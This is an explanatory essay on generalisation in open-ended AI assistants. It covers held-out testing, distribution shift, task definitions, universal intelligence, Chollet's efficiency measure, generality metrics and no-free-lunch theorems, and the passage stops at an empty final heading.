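# Generalisation in open-ended AI systems and the problem of covering unknown uses

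## What is generalisation, and what changes when a system has no fixed task?

In machine learning, generalisation means performing well on cases that played no part in training. A machine-learning system gets its behaviour from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer, so its developers have to ask whether it will handle examples they never showed it. For most of the field's history, each system had one task, such as reading handwritten digits, filtering email or recognising objects in photographs. The question is harder for general-purpose assistants, which respond to whatever a user types. These systems are open-ended, meaning that their developers release them without a list of the uses people will find for them, and new uses keep appearing afterwards.

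The single-job case has a well-understood answer. The trouble with assistants is easiest to see as the loss of what that answer depends on.

### The ordinary case: a spam filter

Suppose a developer collects 50,000 emails and has people label each one as spam or not spam. The developer sets aside 10,000 as held-out test data and gives the other 40,000, the training data, to a learning algorithm, which adjusts a model until its predictions agree with the labels. A high score on the training data doesn't show that the model can classify new emails. As the textbook chapter *Generalization in Classification* points out, a program could score perfectly by storing every training email with its label, and still have to guess at any email it had not stored. Testing on the held-out emails exposes this memorising. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls the split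 the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on.

On $n$ test emails, the filter's empirical error is the fraction it gets wrong:

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big(f(x_i) \neq y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is an email, $y_i$ is its mark and $f(x_i)$ is the filter's verdict. The developer wants a different quantity, the population error $R(f) = P(f(X) \neq Y)$, which is the probability of a mistake on a new email. *Generalization*, another chapter of the textbook, explains that nobody can compute it exactly because nobody has the distribution, which gives the probability of every possible email together with its mark. The test score only estimates the population error, as a poll estimates the result of a vote.

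Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, set out three conditions for the estimate to be a good one. The test data must be independent of the model, so no test email may leak into training. The test emails must be independent draws from a single distribution, and the score holds only for new emails from that distribution. There must also be enough test emails. The standard deviation of the score is at most $\sqrt{0.25/n}$, where $n$ is the number of test cases, so with 10,000 cases a developer can be about 95% confident that the score lies within one percentage point of the population error. A stricter bound, which holds for any finite sample, requires roughly 15,000. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases.

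That calculation depends on random sampling from the right source, not on how varied email is or how the filter works inside. No test can directly confirm that the sampling was right. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe the same-distribution assumption as a guideline for collecting data that strongly limits the population for which the estimate is valid. Even careful researchers can fail to sample from that population. Freiesleben and Zezulka report a study in which Recht and colleagues rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a famous collection of labelled photographs, by imitating the original collection procedure. Well-known image classifiers did about 11 to 14% worse on the new photographs, although their ranking held up. Recht and colleagues attribute the drop to subtle differences in how the two sets were assembled, rather than to years of tuning against the old one.

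### When the cases change

A distribution shift is a difference between the data developers used to train or test a system and the data it receives in use. *Shift Happens* (2021) defines it formally as any change in the joint distribution of inputs $X$ and labels $Y$. Three kinds of shift have standard names.

- *Covariate shift*: the inputs change, but the right answer for any given input does not. Spammers begin to write messages that look like nothing in the training data.
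- *Label shift*: the answers change in frequency, while the inputs that go with each answer look as they did. Spam goes from a tenth of all mail to half of it.
- *Concept shift*: the right answer for the same input changes. Recipients who used to welcome a shop's newsletter now regard it as spam.

Real shifts often combine more than one type. *Machine Learning Q and AI* gives the example of a spam filter trained on email from 2020 and still in use in 2023, when there are new phishing schemes and the definition of spam may also have changed.

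Statisticians have remedies for some of this, but they depend on what the training data covers. For covariate shift, *Environment and Distribution Shift*, from the same textbook, describes a reweighting. If $q(x)$ is the probability of an email in the training data and $p(x)$ its probability in use, the developer weights each training email by $p(x)/q(x)$, so that kinds of message that have become more common count for more. This works only if every kind of message that turns up in use had some chance of appearing in training. Where $q(x)$ is zero and $p(x)$ is not, the weight is infinite and there is no training example to apply it to. The correction for label shift likewise assumes that no new category has appeared. For severe concept shift, the chapter suggests little beyond collecting new labels and retraining from scratch.

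The problem can't be solved without some assumption about how the old and new distributions relate. For example, if the pictures stayed the same but people swapped the labels "cat" and "dog", no amount of looking at the pictures would reveal the change.

Shift can also arise before a system is in use. The chapter describes a startup developing a blood test for a disease that mainly affects older men. Samples from healthy men were harder to get than samples from patients, so the company used blood from university students as its healthy comparison. A classifier could have separated the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels, diet and many other factors unrelated to the disease. It would also have scored very well on held-out samples from the same two groups. Releasing a system can itself cause a shift. If a lender's model favours applicants who wear smart shoes, applicants will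 soon start wearing them without becoming more creditworthy.

### What counts as a task

Through all of this the filter has kept one job. Schlangen (2020), in *Targeting the Benchmark*, defines a language task as a mapping from a space of inputs to a space of outputs or actions, and observes that researchers specify the mapping in two ways. One is a description, such as "translate English into German". The other is a set of examples, such as a few thousand English sentences with their German versions. (His terms are intensional and extensional.)

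The examples in a dataset can fail to match the description of its task. Schlangen imagines a dataset for image description in which every picture shows a giraffe. Each caption could be accurate, but the set would exemplify giraffe description rather than image description. Similarly, if the correct answer to a yes-or-no question about a picture were "yes" exactly when the question mentioned a giraffe, a model could do well without seeing the pictures. Milder mismatches occur in practice. ImageNet's task is described as "image classification", yet 120 of the 1,000 classes in its competition are dog breeds. Freiesleben and Zezulka also cite an estimate that about a fifth of the images have several plausible labels, although the answer key allows only one.

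Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, adopt Schlangen's distinction and note that machine learning tends to let the dataset define the task. Researchers have a good reason to do this, because without a set of examples they have nothing to hold out for testing. The habit also comes partly from DARPA, the American defence research agency, which had paid for much early AI research and had trouble establishing whether the money had produced any progress. In the late 1980s it began to insist on concrete problems with public training data and unseen test data. Modern benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule, descend from that decision. Freiesleben and Zezulka find it ironic that researchers now use benchmark scores to support claims about the general capabilities of language models, because the method was introduced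 to replace such claims.

### An assistant with no fixed task

A general assistant receives its task as part of the input. One user pastes in a contract and asks for a summary, another wants a bug found, and a third wants a week of meals for a diabetic father who hates fish. Each request describes a mapping from inputs to acceptable outputs, perhaps with an example or two. The system's task space is the set of all tasks that people may ask of it.

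The assistant could be said to have a single task, to respond well to whatever comes, but that description leaves almost everything open. Although the task is formally a mapping like any other, it is hard to see how anyone could collect a set of examples and then argue, as Schlangen requires, that the set exemplifies the description. Raji and colleagues think no dataset can do this, and they compare the attempt to a museum that claims to contain everything in the world.

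An open-ended system also has no fixed distribution of requests. A developer who keeps logs can score the assistant on a random sample of last month's requests, and with enough cases and reliable marking, the result is a sound estimate of how well it did that month. Next month there will be new users, and existing users who have learned what the system can do will ask for more. Some of their requests will be of kinds that don't appear in the logs, so reweighting the logged requests can't account for them.

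User context consists of the facts about the user and the setting that change what a good answer is, whether or not they appear in the input. For example, two people might type the same question about whether they can take ibuprofen for a headache. If one is healthy and the other has kidney disease but does not think to mention it, they need different answers even though the system receives the same input. *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives a lower-stakes example in which names for soft drinks vary across the United States, so the right output of a translation system may depend on where its user is.

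If $c$ stands for the context, then

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_c P(y \mid x, c)\, P(c \mid x)$$

The right answer to a question is thus an average over the people who might ask it. A test with one correct answer per question fixes one value of $c$, usually the one its writer had in mind. If the share of people asking about ibuprofen who have kidney disease rises, $P(y \mid x)$ changes even though the right answer for each kind of person stays the same. To an observer who cannot see $c$, this looks just like concept shift. A larger test set does not help, because the extra questions leave out the same facts about the user.

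### Two words that need care

In research, "open-ended" can also describe a process that keeps producing novel and learnable things without end. This differs from having an open set of uses, since a program that invents new mazes forever may have only one use, and an assistant with countless uses need not invent anything. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, comes closer to the sense that concerns uses when he writes of open-ended systems that can handle entirely new tasks, which share only abstract features with earlier ones. But he is describing an ability. Whether a system's uses are open-ended depends only on what people may ask of it, even if it handles new tasks badly.

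"Coverage" is the share of a stated space that a set of cases reaches. The cases may be training data, which the system had a chance to learn from, or tests, which show what somebody has checked. If a model is trained on much of the web, its training data may well include questions about Icelandic inheritance tax that no benchmark includes, so it may answer them well without anybody knowing. A test may also contain a type of puzzle that was absent from training, and success on it is then evidence of generalisation. Writers do not always distinguish the two kinds of coverage. ImageNet's creators, as quoted by Raji and colleagues, claimed that it had "the most comprehensive and diverse coverage of the image world", and researchers used the collection for both training and testing.

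Coverage also depends on how one counts. A test that includes nine of the ten known kinds of spam covers 90% of the kinds. If the tenth kind makes up half of all incoming spam, the same test covers only 50% of incoming spam. Calculating either figure requires a list of the kinds.

A small experiment at the AI company DeepMind shows why it matters to state the space. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2020) compares two agents that had to pick up a reward in a simulated square room. Agent A trained with the reward anywhere in the room, and agent B only with the reward in the southern quadrant. In tests with the reward in the south, the two performed similarly, with success rates of 0.988 and 0.965. When the researchers moved the reward elsewhere, agent A's success rate hardly changed, while agent B's fell to 0.711 in the west, 0.507 in the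 east and 0.230 in the north.

Déletang and colleagues say that an agent generalises robustly when it completes any task within a desired class. Since they could not test every task in the class, they divided it into parts and estimated the success rate in each. They could do this because they knew the shape of the room, and so knew to test the north as well as the south. Agent B's score of 0.965 was accurate for rewards in the south. Every held-out score likewise measures how a system performs on some population of cases, but for a general assistant nobody can specify that population.

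## What would it mean to generalise across tasks nobody has listed?

Researchers have tried to define what it would mean for a system to do well on tasks that nobody has listed. Instead of a list, their definitions use a weighting of tasks, a scope that the tasks must fall within, or an observer who judges what is new. Somebody has to choose the weighting, scope or observer, and that choice can determine which of two systems looks better.

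Suppose system A scores 0.9 on coding tasks, 0.6 on writing and 0.4 on health questions, while system B scores 0.7 on each. There are several ways to combine each system's three scores into one.

| Rule | A | B | Better system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average with weights 0.6 (coding), 0.3 (writing), 0.1 (health) | 0.76 | 0.70 | A |
| Average with equal weights | 0.63 | 0.70 | B |
| Lowest score | 0.40 | 0.70 | B |

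A software company might choose the weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 because its staff mostly want code, but a nurse who never programs would choose very different ones. A fairly small shift in the weights would also change the ranking. If the share of health questions rose from 0.1 to 0.22 and coding fell from 0.6 to 0.48, A and B would tie at 0.70. Any further shift in that direction would put B ahead, although neither system had changed.

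### Averaging over a source of tasks

The method for testing a spam filter extends to new tasks if the tasks themselves arrive at random. Blanchard and colleagues worked out this idea in 2011 for a problem that now goes by the name of domain generalisation. They assumed a distribution over tasks, from which the training tasks are a sample, and looked for a system that would do well on the next task from the same distribution. If $\tau$ is the distribution and $R_T(f)$ is the error of system $f$ on task $T$, the developer wants a small value of

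$$\mathcal{E}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{T \sim \tau}\big[R_T(f)\big]$$

In spam filtering, for example, each person's mailbox can be treated as a separate task, since people receive different mail and differ in what they regard as spam. A provider trains a filter on mail labelled by some volunteers. The filter then has to work for a new customer who has labelled nothing, although it may use the customer's unlabelled mail as a clue to what sort of mailbox it is.

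The provider doesn't need a list of mailboxes, because a random sample can represent mailboxes that nobody has looked at. But the sample size is now the number of mailboxes rather than the number of emails. Suppose the provider tests the filter on 10,000 emails from 40 mailboxes. The standard deviation of the average score across mailboxes can be as high as $\sqrt{0.25/40}$, or about 0.079, so the 95% margin could be about 16 percentage points. The margin was one point with 10,000 independent emails from a single distribution.

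It is hard to say what source an assistant's tasks would be drawn from. Benchmark tasks are seldom a random sample of anything, because benchmark builders tend to pick tasks that they can find data for and whose answers they can mark. A developer could sample from last month's requests, but that would mean choosing to weight tasks by how often last month's users requested them.

### Every computable environment, with simple ones counting most

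One way to avoid choosing a source is to include everything. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and condensed them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Many of the psychologists had stressed learning and adaptation. Legg and Hutter argued that this emphasis only makes sense if the environment may contain situations the individual could not have anticipated.

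Their formal version has an agent and an environment that exchange signals. The agent sends actions, and the environment returns observations along with a reward, which is a number indicating how well the agent is doing. Legg and Hutter considered having someone explain the goal in words, but thought this assumed too much about the agent, since even a dog or a cat gets little from an explanation. The universal intelligence of an agent $\pi$ is

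$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer program could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the agent's expected total reward in environment $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. Each additional bit halves an environment's weight, so an environment that takes ten more bits to describe than another counts for 1/1,024 as much.

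The weights have to be unequal because $E$ is infinite, and equal positive weights would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter based this weighting on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data. An agent that has seen 1, 2, 3, 4 and expects 5 will do well in the simple environments where the pattern continues, which carry the most weight.

The weights don't depend on what people need. Suppose the shortest programs for the writing and health environments are three and five bits longer, respectively, than the one for coding. Coding then counts 8 times as much as writing and 32 times as much as health. If those were the only environments and the weights were rescaled to add up to one, system A would score 0.85 and system B 0.70. A would score higher because code is easy to simulate, which is not a reason for a hospital to buy A.

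The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, welcome the attempt to tie intelligence to decisions across many environments but reject giving simpler environments more weight. They know of no serious foundation for believing that simpler environments are more likely to be real. They think science suggests otherwise, because simple things everywhere combine into complicated ones, as molecules do into cells and people into firms. They accept that simplicity has a clear meaning when comparing how much computation two algorithms need. They also cite Sterkenburg's recent defence of Occam's razor in learning theory, which does not depend on the truth being simple. It supports preferring simple hypotheses as a way of learning, but it doesn't give each environment a probability.

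$K$ also depends on the choice of programming language, because it measures program length. Chollet gives the standard reply that changing the universal language alters every length by at most a constant. That constant is harmless for most purposes, but here it appears in an exponent. If a new language shortens the program for one environment by 20 bits and leaves the program for another unchanged, the relative weight of the two environments changes by a factor of about a million.

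No one can calculate the result exactly, either. Legg and Veness (2011) write in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that the measure is "only asymptotically computable", which makes it hard to build a practical test from it. A program can approach the true value, but no one knows how far off it still is.

### The worst task in a stated class

Dominitz and Manski start from decision theory, where the decision maker begins without any probabilities. The decision maker writes down the available choices, the possible states of the world, and a function that gives the value of each choice in each state. They must specify the set of states in advance. In Dominitz and Manski's terms, decision theory deals with "known unknowns" and can't help with unknown unknowns.

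We can apply this to AI systems by treating each possible task as a state and each system as a choice. Some systems can then be compared without weighting the tasks. One system weakly dominates another if it does at least as well on every task and better on at least one. A system that scored 0.6 on coding, writing and health would lose to B under any weighting that gives all three tasks some weight. But neither A nor B dominates the other, and Dominitz and Manski see no uniquely best way to choose among undominated options. They quote the statistician Ferguson, who called situations in which a single rule is best in every state "rare and uninteresting".

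One reasonable rule is to judge each system by its worst result. If $\mathcal{C}$ is a class of tasks and $s_T(f)$ is the score of system $f$ on task $T$, the rule picks the system with the highest value of

$$W(f) = \min_{T \in \mathcal{C}} s_T(f)$$

Judging a system by its worst result makes sense when success on one task cannot compensate for failure on another. A user with kidney disease who gets bad advice about ibuprofen gains nothing from the assistant's skill at coding. Looking at the worst result can also expose weaknesses that an average hides. The DeepMind agent that trained only with rewards in the south of the room had an average success rate of 0.60 across the four quadrants, but only 0.23 in its worst quadrant.

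The result then depends on which tasks the class includes. If someone adds a task that no system can do, such as predicting next week's lottery numbers, every system's worst score falls to about zero and the rule can no longer rank them. A common fix is to compare regret, the shortfall from the best achievable score. If the higher of A's and B's scores on each task is the best achievable, A's largest regret is 0.3, on health, and B's is 0.2, on coding, so B still wins. The lottery task doesn't affect this ranking because no system has any regret on it. However, calculating regret requires knowing how well a system could do on each task, which is hard to know for tasks nobody has listed.

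Testing is also less informative about the worst case than about the average. A random sample of tasks gives an estimate of average performance with a margin of error. The lowest score in the sample is only an upper limit on the worst case, because the system may do worse on some untested task. For a few classes of task, a proof can cover the untested cases. For example, a programmer can prove that a sorting algorithm works on every list of whole numbers without enumerating them. Chollet does not count this as generalisation, because the program faces no uncertainty.

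### New to the system or new to its developer

Chollet grades generalisation by how much new cases differ from old ones. *Local generalisation* is the ability to handle new cases from a known distribution, for one task or a well-defined set of tasks, after training on a dense sample of examples. The spam filter has this ability. *Broad generalisation* covers a category of related tasks without further human help, including situations the system's creators could not have foreseen. His example is a household robot that can enter an unfamiliar kitchen and make coffee. *Extreme generalisation*, his name for the open-ended ability described earlier, extends to entirely new tasks across a wide range of domains. In 2019, he thought the only examples were humans and possibly some other intelligent species.

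Whether a system has generalised depends on what counts as new, and Chollet points out that a situation can be new to the system without being new to the people who built it. For example, an engineer might study 1,000 emails and write a program with rules for spotting spam. The program has never processed an email, so even those 1,000 are new to it. But the engineer has seen them all, so the program's success on them shows only that the rules fit the emails they were based on. Chollet therefore distinguishes *system-centric* generalisation, to situations the system has not encountered, from *developer-aware* generalisation, to situations that neither the system nor its developer has encountered.

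The distinction matters for any test whose tasks developers can see beforehand. In the 1960s, a program called ANALOGY could solve geometric puzzles of the kind found in intelligence tests because its author, Evans, had worked out their abstract form himself and put the solution into the program. Chollet sees the same problem in test suites with many tasks. A larger suite measures more skills, but developers who know all the tasks can still prepare for each one.

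Developers can also raise a system's skill by giving it more data. Chollet describes a program that stores situations with the right response to each, and responds to a new situation by looking up the most similar one it has stored. With unlimited examples it could master any video game, but it would generalise no further than its fixed measure of similarity allowed. He compares it to OpenAI Five, which learned the game Dota 2 from the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. It played a version of the game with 16 characters instead of more than 100. Players who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days of OpenAI opening it to the public.

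To test for developer-aware generalisation, he built ARC, a benchmark of puzzles in which the system has to turn one pattern of coloured squares into another. Each puzzle comes with about three worked examples. In the original version, 200 of the 600 evaluation puzzles were private so that they would be new to the developers. The puzzles are also varied, which is meant to make each one new to the system.

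The developers of an assistant trained on much of the web may never have thought about a task that appeared many times in its training data, such as drafting a complaint under Portuguese tenancy law. Good performance on it would surprise them, but it wouldn't be developer-aware generalisation because the task was already in the training data. To show that a task is new to such a system, somebody has to search the training data for similar tasks and decide how similar two tasks must be to count as the same.

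### Efficiency over a chosen scope

Since either built-in knowledge or training data can produce high skill, Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns both into new skills. The definition applies over a *scope*, which is a set of tasks together with the value placed on doing each of them well. In a slightly simplified notation, his formula is

$$I = \underset{T \in \text{scope}}{\text{Avg}}\left[\omega_T\,\theta_T \sum_{C} \Pr(C)\,\frac{GD_{T,C}}{P_T + E_{T,C}}\right]$$

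For each task $T$, $\theta_T$ is the level of skill that counts as solving it, and $\omega_T$ is the value placed on reaching that level. $C$ is a course of training that brings the system's skill up to $\theta_T$. The fraction compares how much the system had to work out for itself with how much it was given.

- $P_T$ stands for priors: the share of the information in the solution that the system contained before training.
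- $E_{T,C}$ stands for experience: the relevant new information that the system received during training, on the same scale.
- $GD_{T,C}$ is the generalisation difficulty: the share of the solution that one would still have to supply if one already had the untrained system and the shortest program that does perfectly on the training cases.

Chollet illustrates generalisation difficulty with points on a line. Suppose the training data are two points, one at −0.75 labelled "false" and one at 0.15 labelled "true". A very short program that fits both is "positive numbers are true". If the next point is at −0.1 and labelled "true", this program gets it wrong. A longer program, which stores both training points and copies the label of the nearest, gets it right. He concludes that preparing for an uncertain future means keeping information that would have been useless in the past, which puts him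 at odds with the appeal to Occam's razor in universal intelligence. But the example shows only that the shortest program *can* fail, because the short program would have been right if the point at −0.1 had been "false".

The denominator separates fast learners from slow ones. Suppose two systems start with the same knowledge and reach the same skill, but one learns all it needs from the first ten steps of a training course and the other needs a hundred. The formula counts only those ten steps as experience for the first system and all hundred for the second, so the first gets the higher score.

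This definition compares A and B differently from the averages, because their scores alone don't show which is more intelligent. A may owe its 0.9 on coding to an enormous supply of coding exercises, while B reached 0.7 on everything with much less help. Chollet recommends comparing systems only over a shared scope, at the same level of skill and with similar priors, and then asking which needed less experience. That comparison is useful to someone who expects an assistant to be used for things its developers didn't prepare for. Existing knowledge lowers a system's score on this definition, but a person who wants a correct answer about tenancy law today has no reason to mind if the system already knew it.

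The formula relies on shortest programs, which nobody can compute exactly, so Chollet suggests using approximations. He calls the value of one scope over another "entirely subjective". He thinks intelligence, like physical fitness, has no absolute scale. Human bodies can climb Everest and swim across lakes, far outside the conditions they evolved for, but are useless on Venus. Human minds have similar limits. People are good at finding a short route through a small set of points, but at finding the longest route they do worse than one of the simplest known rules of thumb. He therefore considers it necessary to take the tasks within human experience as his scope. That scope still leaves room for argument, because it includes both coding and health, and the formula needs an $\omega_T$ for each.

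### Generality without high capability

A system could also be general without being very good. In *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) imagine an assistant that can do a wide range of tasks, but only simple ones. They propose one measure for how difficult a task an agent can handle and another for how evenly it covers the easier tasks.

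Their example compares two agents with the same average score, 0.625, on six tasks. The first scores something on every task, while the second fails two of them completely. The first looks more general until they take the difficulty of the tasks into account, and then the second does. The second agent solves the easy problems consistently and does worse on the hard ones. The first fails some problems at every level of difficulty, because it always gets one kind of problem wrong and that kind is scattered across the six tasks.

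Let $\psi(h)$ be an agent's average success on problems of difficulty $h$. Its capability is the area under this curve, and its generality is one divided by a quantity called spread:

$$\Psi = \int_0^\infty \psi(h)\,dh \qquad S = \sqrt{2\int_0^\infty h\,\psi(h)\,dh - \Psi^2} \qquad \Gamma = \frac{1}{S}$$

An agent that solves everything up to difficulty 5 and nothing beyond it has a capability of 5, a spread of 0 and infinite generality. An agent that solves half of the problems at every difficulty up to 10 also has a capability of 5, but its spread is 5 and its generality 0.2. A difficulty scale thus partly replaces the missing list of tasks. If a highly general agent can do one task, it can probably do any easier one, so a user who can judge the difficulty of a new request can predict whether the agent will manage it.

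Whether system A or B is more general depends on how their three tasks are ranked by difficulty. Suppose coding is easiest, writing is harder and health questions are hardest, with each task spanning one unit of difficulty. B has more capability, 2.1 against 1.9. But A has a generality of 0.96 against B's 0.73, even though B scores the same on every task and A's scores fall as the tasks get harder. If the order is reversed, A's generality drops to 0.57 and B becomes the more general system.

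Hernández-Orallo and colleagues found evidence that the two properties are not always correlated. They gave 496 people a set of 23 mazes of varying difficulty, and the correlation between capability and generality (rescaled to run from −1 to 1) was only 0.03. About 13% of the participants did worse on easy mazes than on hard ones, perhaps because they used a strategy that suited only some layouts. In a test on continuing series of letters, two simple programs based on arithmetic progressions achieved very high capability but were less general than most of the 48 humans. They solved some difficult series of the type they were built for but failed on easy series of other types. In an object-recognition experiment with humans, monkeys and neural networks, however, the correlation was 0.92, which the researchers thought might be a product of the experimental design.

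The choice of difficulty scale also affected which program came out as most general in these studies. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues used two scales to analyse 419 programs that sort iris flowers into three species. One rated a flower as difficult if many of the ten most similar flowers belonged to other species, and the other counted the steps a decision tree needed to classify it. The most general program was a type of decision tree on the first scale and a support vector machine, a different type of classifier, on the second. For an assistant, the scale would have to cover essays, medical advice and software at once, and it is unclear what would make a condolence letter harder or easier than a spreadsheet formula. Difficulty can also be measured by how many agents fail a task, but then somebody has to choose the agents.

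### Endless novelty and its observer

In its narrower research sense, "open-ended" describes a process that keeps producing new things. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines it through an observer who watches a sequence of artifacts, such as game-playing strategies, aircraft designs or scientific papers. After seeing the first $t$ artifacts, the observer tries to predict a later one, number $T$, and $\ell(t,T)$ measures how wrong the prediction is. The process is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions.

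*Novelty* means that there is always something harder to predict further on:

$$\forall t,\ \forall T > t,\ \exists T' > T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

*Learnability* means that seeing more of the history makes any given artifact easier to predict:

$$\forall T,\ \forall t < T,\ \forall t' \text{ with } t < t' < T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

Random static on a television shows why novelty and learnability are both necessary. A viewer can never predict the next frame exactly, but gradually learns that every pattern of dots is equally likely. After that there is nothing left to learn, so novelty fails. If someone keeps switching the television to a channel with a different, arbitrary pattern of noise, each switch may surprise the viewer, but learnability fails because the channels watched so far don't help predict the next one.

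Hughes and colleagues leave the choice of observer open in their definition. A machine that designs aircraft may be open-ended for a student of aerospace engineering. A mouse would find the designs unpredictable but could never learn from them, and an alien with vast knowledge of flight might understand them all and find none of them new. The observer's measure of error also determines which features matter. For example, a research student reading a laboratory's papers will try to predict the methods and ignore the fonts. Hughes and colleagues require the observer to fix this measure before knowing anything about the process, because otherwise an observer could ignore the artifacts and find novelty in their own inventions. They give priority to human observers, partly because people want artifacts that are valuable to them.

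Whether a system is open-ended can also change with time. Someone who reads ever more complex Wikipedia articles may find the sequence open-ended until they begin to forget the earlier ones and a longer history stops helping. Hughes and colleagues allow for processes that are open-ended only up to some time horizon, such as the training of the game-playing agent AdA, where novelty began to level off after about a month.

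They argued in 2024 that, on this definition, a language model trained on a fixed dataset is not open-ended for an observer who can model the same data, because the model will eventually stop surprising that observer. They noted that developers' periodic retraining of models on new data complicates this, as does the effect of users' input on a model's output. The argument has no bearing on whether the model's set of uses is open.

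The definition doesn't measure performance on new tasks either, but it bears on the hope that an endless supply of new tasks will prepare a system for the unexpected. Self-play in Go shows the limits of that hope. Programs that learn by playing against themselves have kept finding strategies that surprised human experts and taught them something. Yet researchers looking for weaknesses beat reimplementations of AlphaZero, one of the strongest of these programs, with strategies simple enough for amateurs to learn. Self-play had left unexplored a part of the game that a beginner could reach. As Hughes and colleagues put it, novelty and learnability "give no guarantee of coverage". A stream of coding puzzles could remain novel and learnable for a human programmer indefinitely without ever including a question about health.

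## Can any learner generalise to every task?

No learner can generalise to every task if all possible tasks count equally. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved this for supervised learning, where a system learns from labelled examples. People now call this the no-free-lunch theorem. For every task on which a learner succeeds, there is another possible task on which it fails by the same margin. Any useful definition of generality must therefore favour some tasks over others, and researchers disagree about what could justify this.

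### Three emails and two labels

Suppose only three emails can exist, and a spam filter has seen labels for two of them. Email 1 was spam (S) and email 2 was not (N). A target function is a rule that gives every email its correct label. With three emails, there are eight possible target functions.

| | f₁ | f₂ | f₃ | f₄ | f₅ | f₆ | f₇ | f₈ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email 1 (seen: S) | S | S | S | S | N | N | N | N |
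| Email 2 (seen: N) | S | S | N | N | S | S | N | N |
| Email 3 (unseen) | S | N | S | N | S | N | S | N |

Only f₃ and f₄ fit the labels of the first two emails, and they disagree about email 3. Whatever the filter predicts, it will be right under one function and wrong under the other, so its average accuracy is 50%. This holds whether the filter copies the label of the most similar email, always predicts "spam" or guesses at random. Different labels for the first two emails would leave a different pair of functions, which would also disagree about email 3.

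The same thing happens with any number of emails. If there are $m$ possible inputs and the learner has seen $n$ of them, $2^{m-n}$ functions fit the data, and exactly half of these label any given unseen input as spam. For every learner $A$ and every $n < m$,

$$\frac{1}{2^m}\sum_{f} \text{err}(A, f) = \frac{1}{2}$$

where $\text{err}(A,f)$ is the share of unseen inputs that $A$ gets wrong after training on $n$ examples labelled by $f$. In Wolpert's full version, some inputs may be more common than others, and the same input may have different labels on different occasions. Only the labelling rules have to count equally.

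The theorem concerns errors on unseen inputs. Wolpert showed that it holds when each answer is scored as right or wrong, but not when the score is the squared distance from the truth. For example, if spam is 1 and other mail is 0, a filter that always answers 0.5 has a squared error of 0.25 on every email. A filter that guesses 0 or 1 has an average squared error of 0.5, so the first filter does better even if nothing can be learned.

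Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, show that learners share the same distribution of errors across all possible histories, as well as the same average. In their example, someone predicts on each of three mornings whether the breakfast oatmeal will be tasty, using only what happened on the mornings before. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible prediction rules. Every rule makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the last, so the rules differ only in which histories they predict well.

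### Does past success count?

An email filter's high score on thousands of held-out emails is compatible with the theorem, and is strong evidence that the labels people give to email follow some pattern. If all target functions were equally likely, each unseen label would be like a coin toss. Even getting 5,500 out of 10,000 right would almost never happen, because it is ten standard deviations above the expected 5,000.

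Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, accepts that some algorithms work better than others in practice, but argues that past success cannot justify expecting more of it without an assumption about which problems will come next. He imagines two professors, Smith and Jones, who each design an algorithm for every problem they receive. Smith's algorithms have usually beaten Jones's. One could predict that Smith will keep winning, or that the two will swap places from now on. Averaged over all possible universes, the two predictions do equally well. The same argument applies to an assistant that has succeeded on a thousand kinds of task and is then given a new kind.

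Choosing a model by its held-out score depends on a similar assumption. Wolpert compares two scientists who test several algorithms on held-out data, one of whom keeps the best and the other the worst. Averaged over all target functions, their chosen algorithms do equally well on unseen inputs. He doubts any scientist would choose the second method, but says nobody has managed to write down the assumption that makes the first better.

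Sterkenburg and Grünwald think the no-free-lunch argument puts the burden of proof in the wrong place. Giving every target function the same probability amounts to assuming that the seen labels carry no information about the unseen ones, so it is unsurprising that no algorithm can learn. They see no reason to accept that assumption, or even to suppose that learning problems arise according to a fixed set of probabilities. Wolpert replies that he isn't claiming the real distribution is uniform, and that knowing it isn't uniform would still not be enough to determine which algorithm to use.

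A weaker version of the theorem survives this criticism because it needs no probabilities. For any algorithm that works from data alone, there is a situation in which it does badly and another algorithm does well. Sterkenburg and Grünwald conclude that every such algorithm has an inductive bias, a built-in preference for some patterns over others. In many standard methods, the user supplies this preference separately, as a model (a set of candidate rules). The method can then come with a guarantee that it will do about as well as the best rule in the set. The developer of a spam filter can choose a set suited to email, but the developer of a general assistant needs assumptions that also suit contracts, recipes and medical questions.

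Equal averages also require a very unusual collection of tasks. *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, by Igel and Toussaint, discusses the related theorem for algorithms that search for the best value of a function. When the functions in a collection are equally likely, all search algorithms perform equally well on average only if the collection is closed under permutation. This means that shuffling the values of any function in the collection among its inputs always gives a function that is also in the collection. For example, a collection that included the map of a mountain range would also have to include every map with the same heights rearranged, however randomly. Igel and Toussaint think collections of practical problems are unlikely to meet this condition.

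### Do real tasks favour simple patterns?

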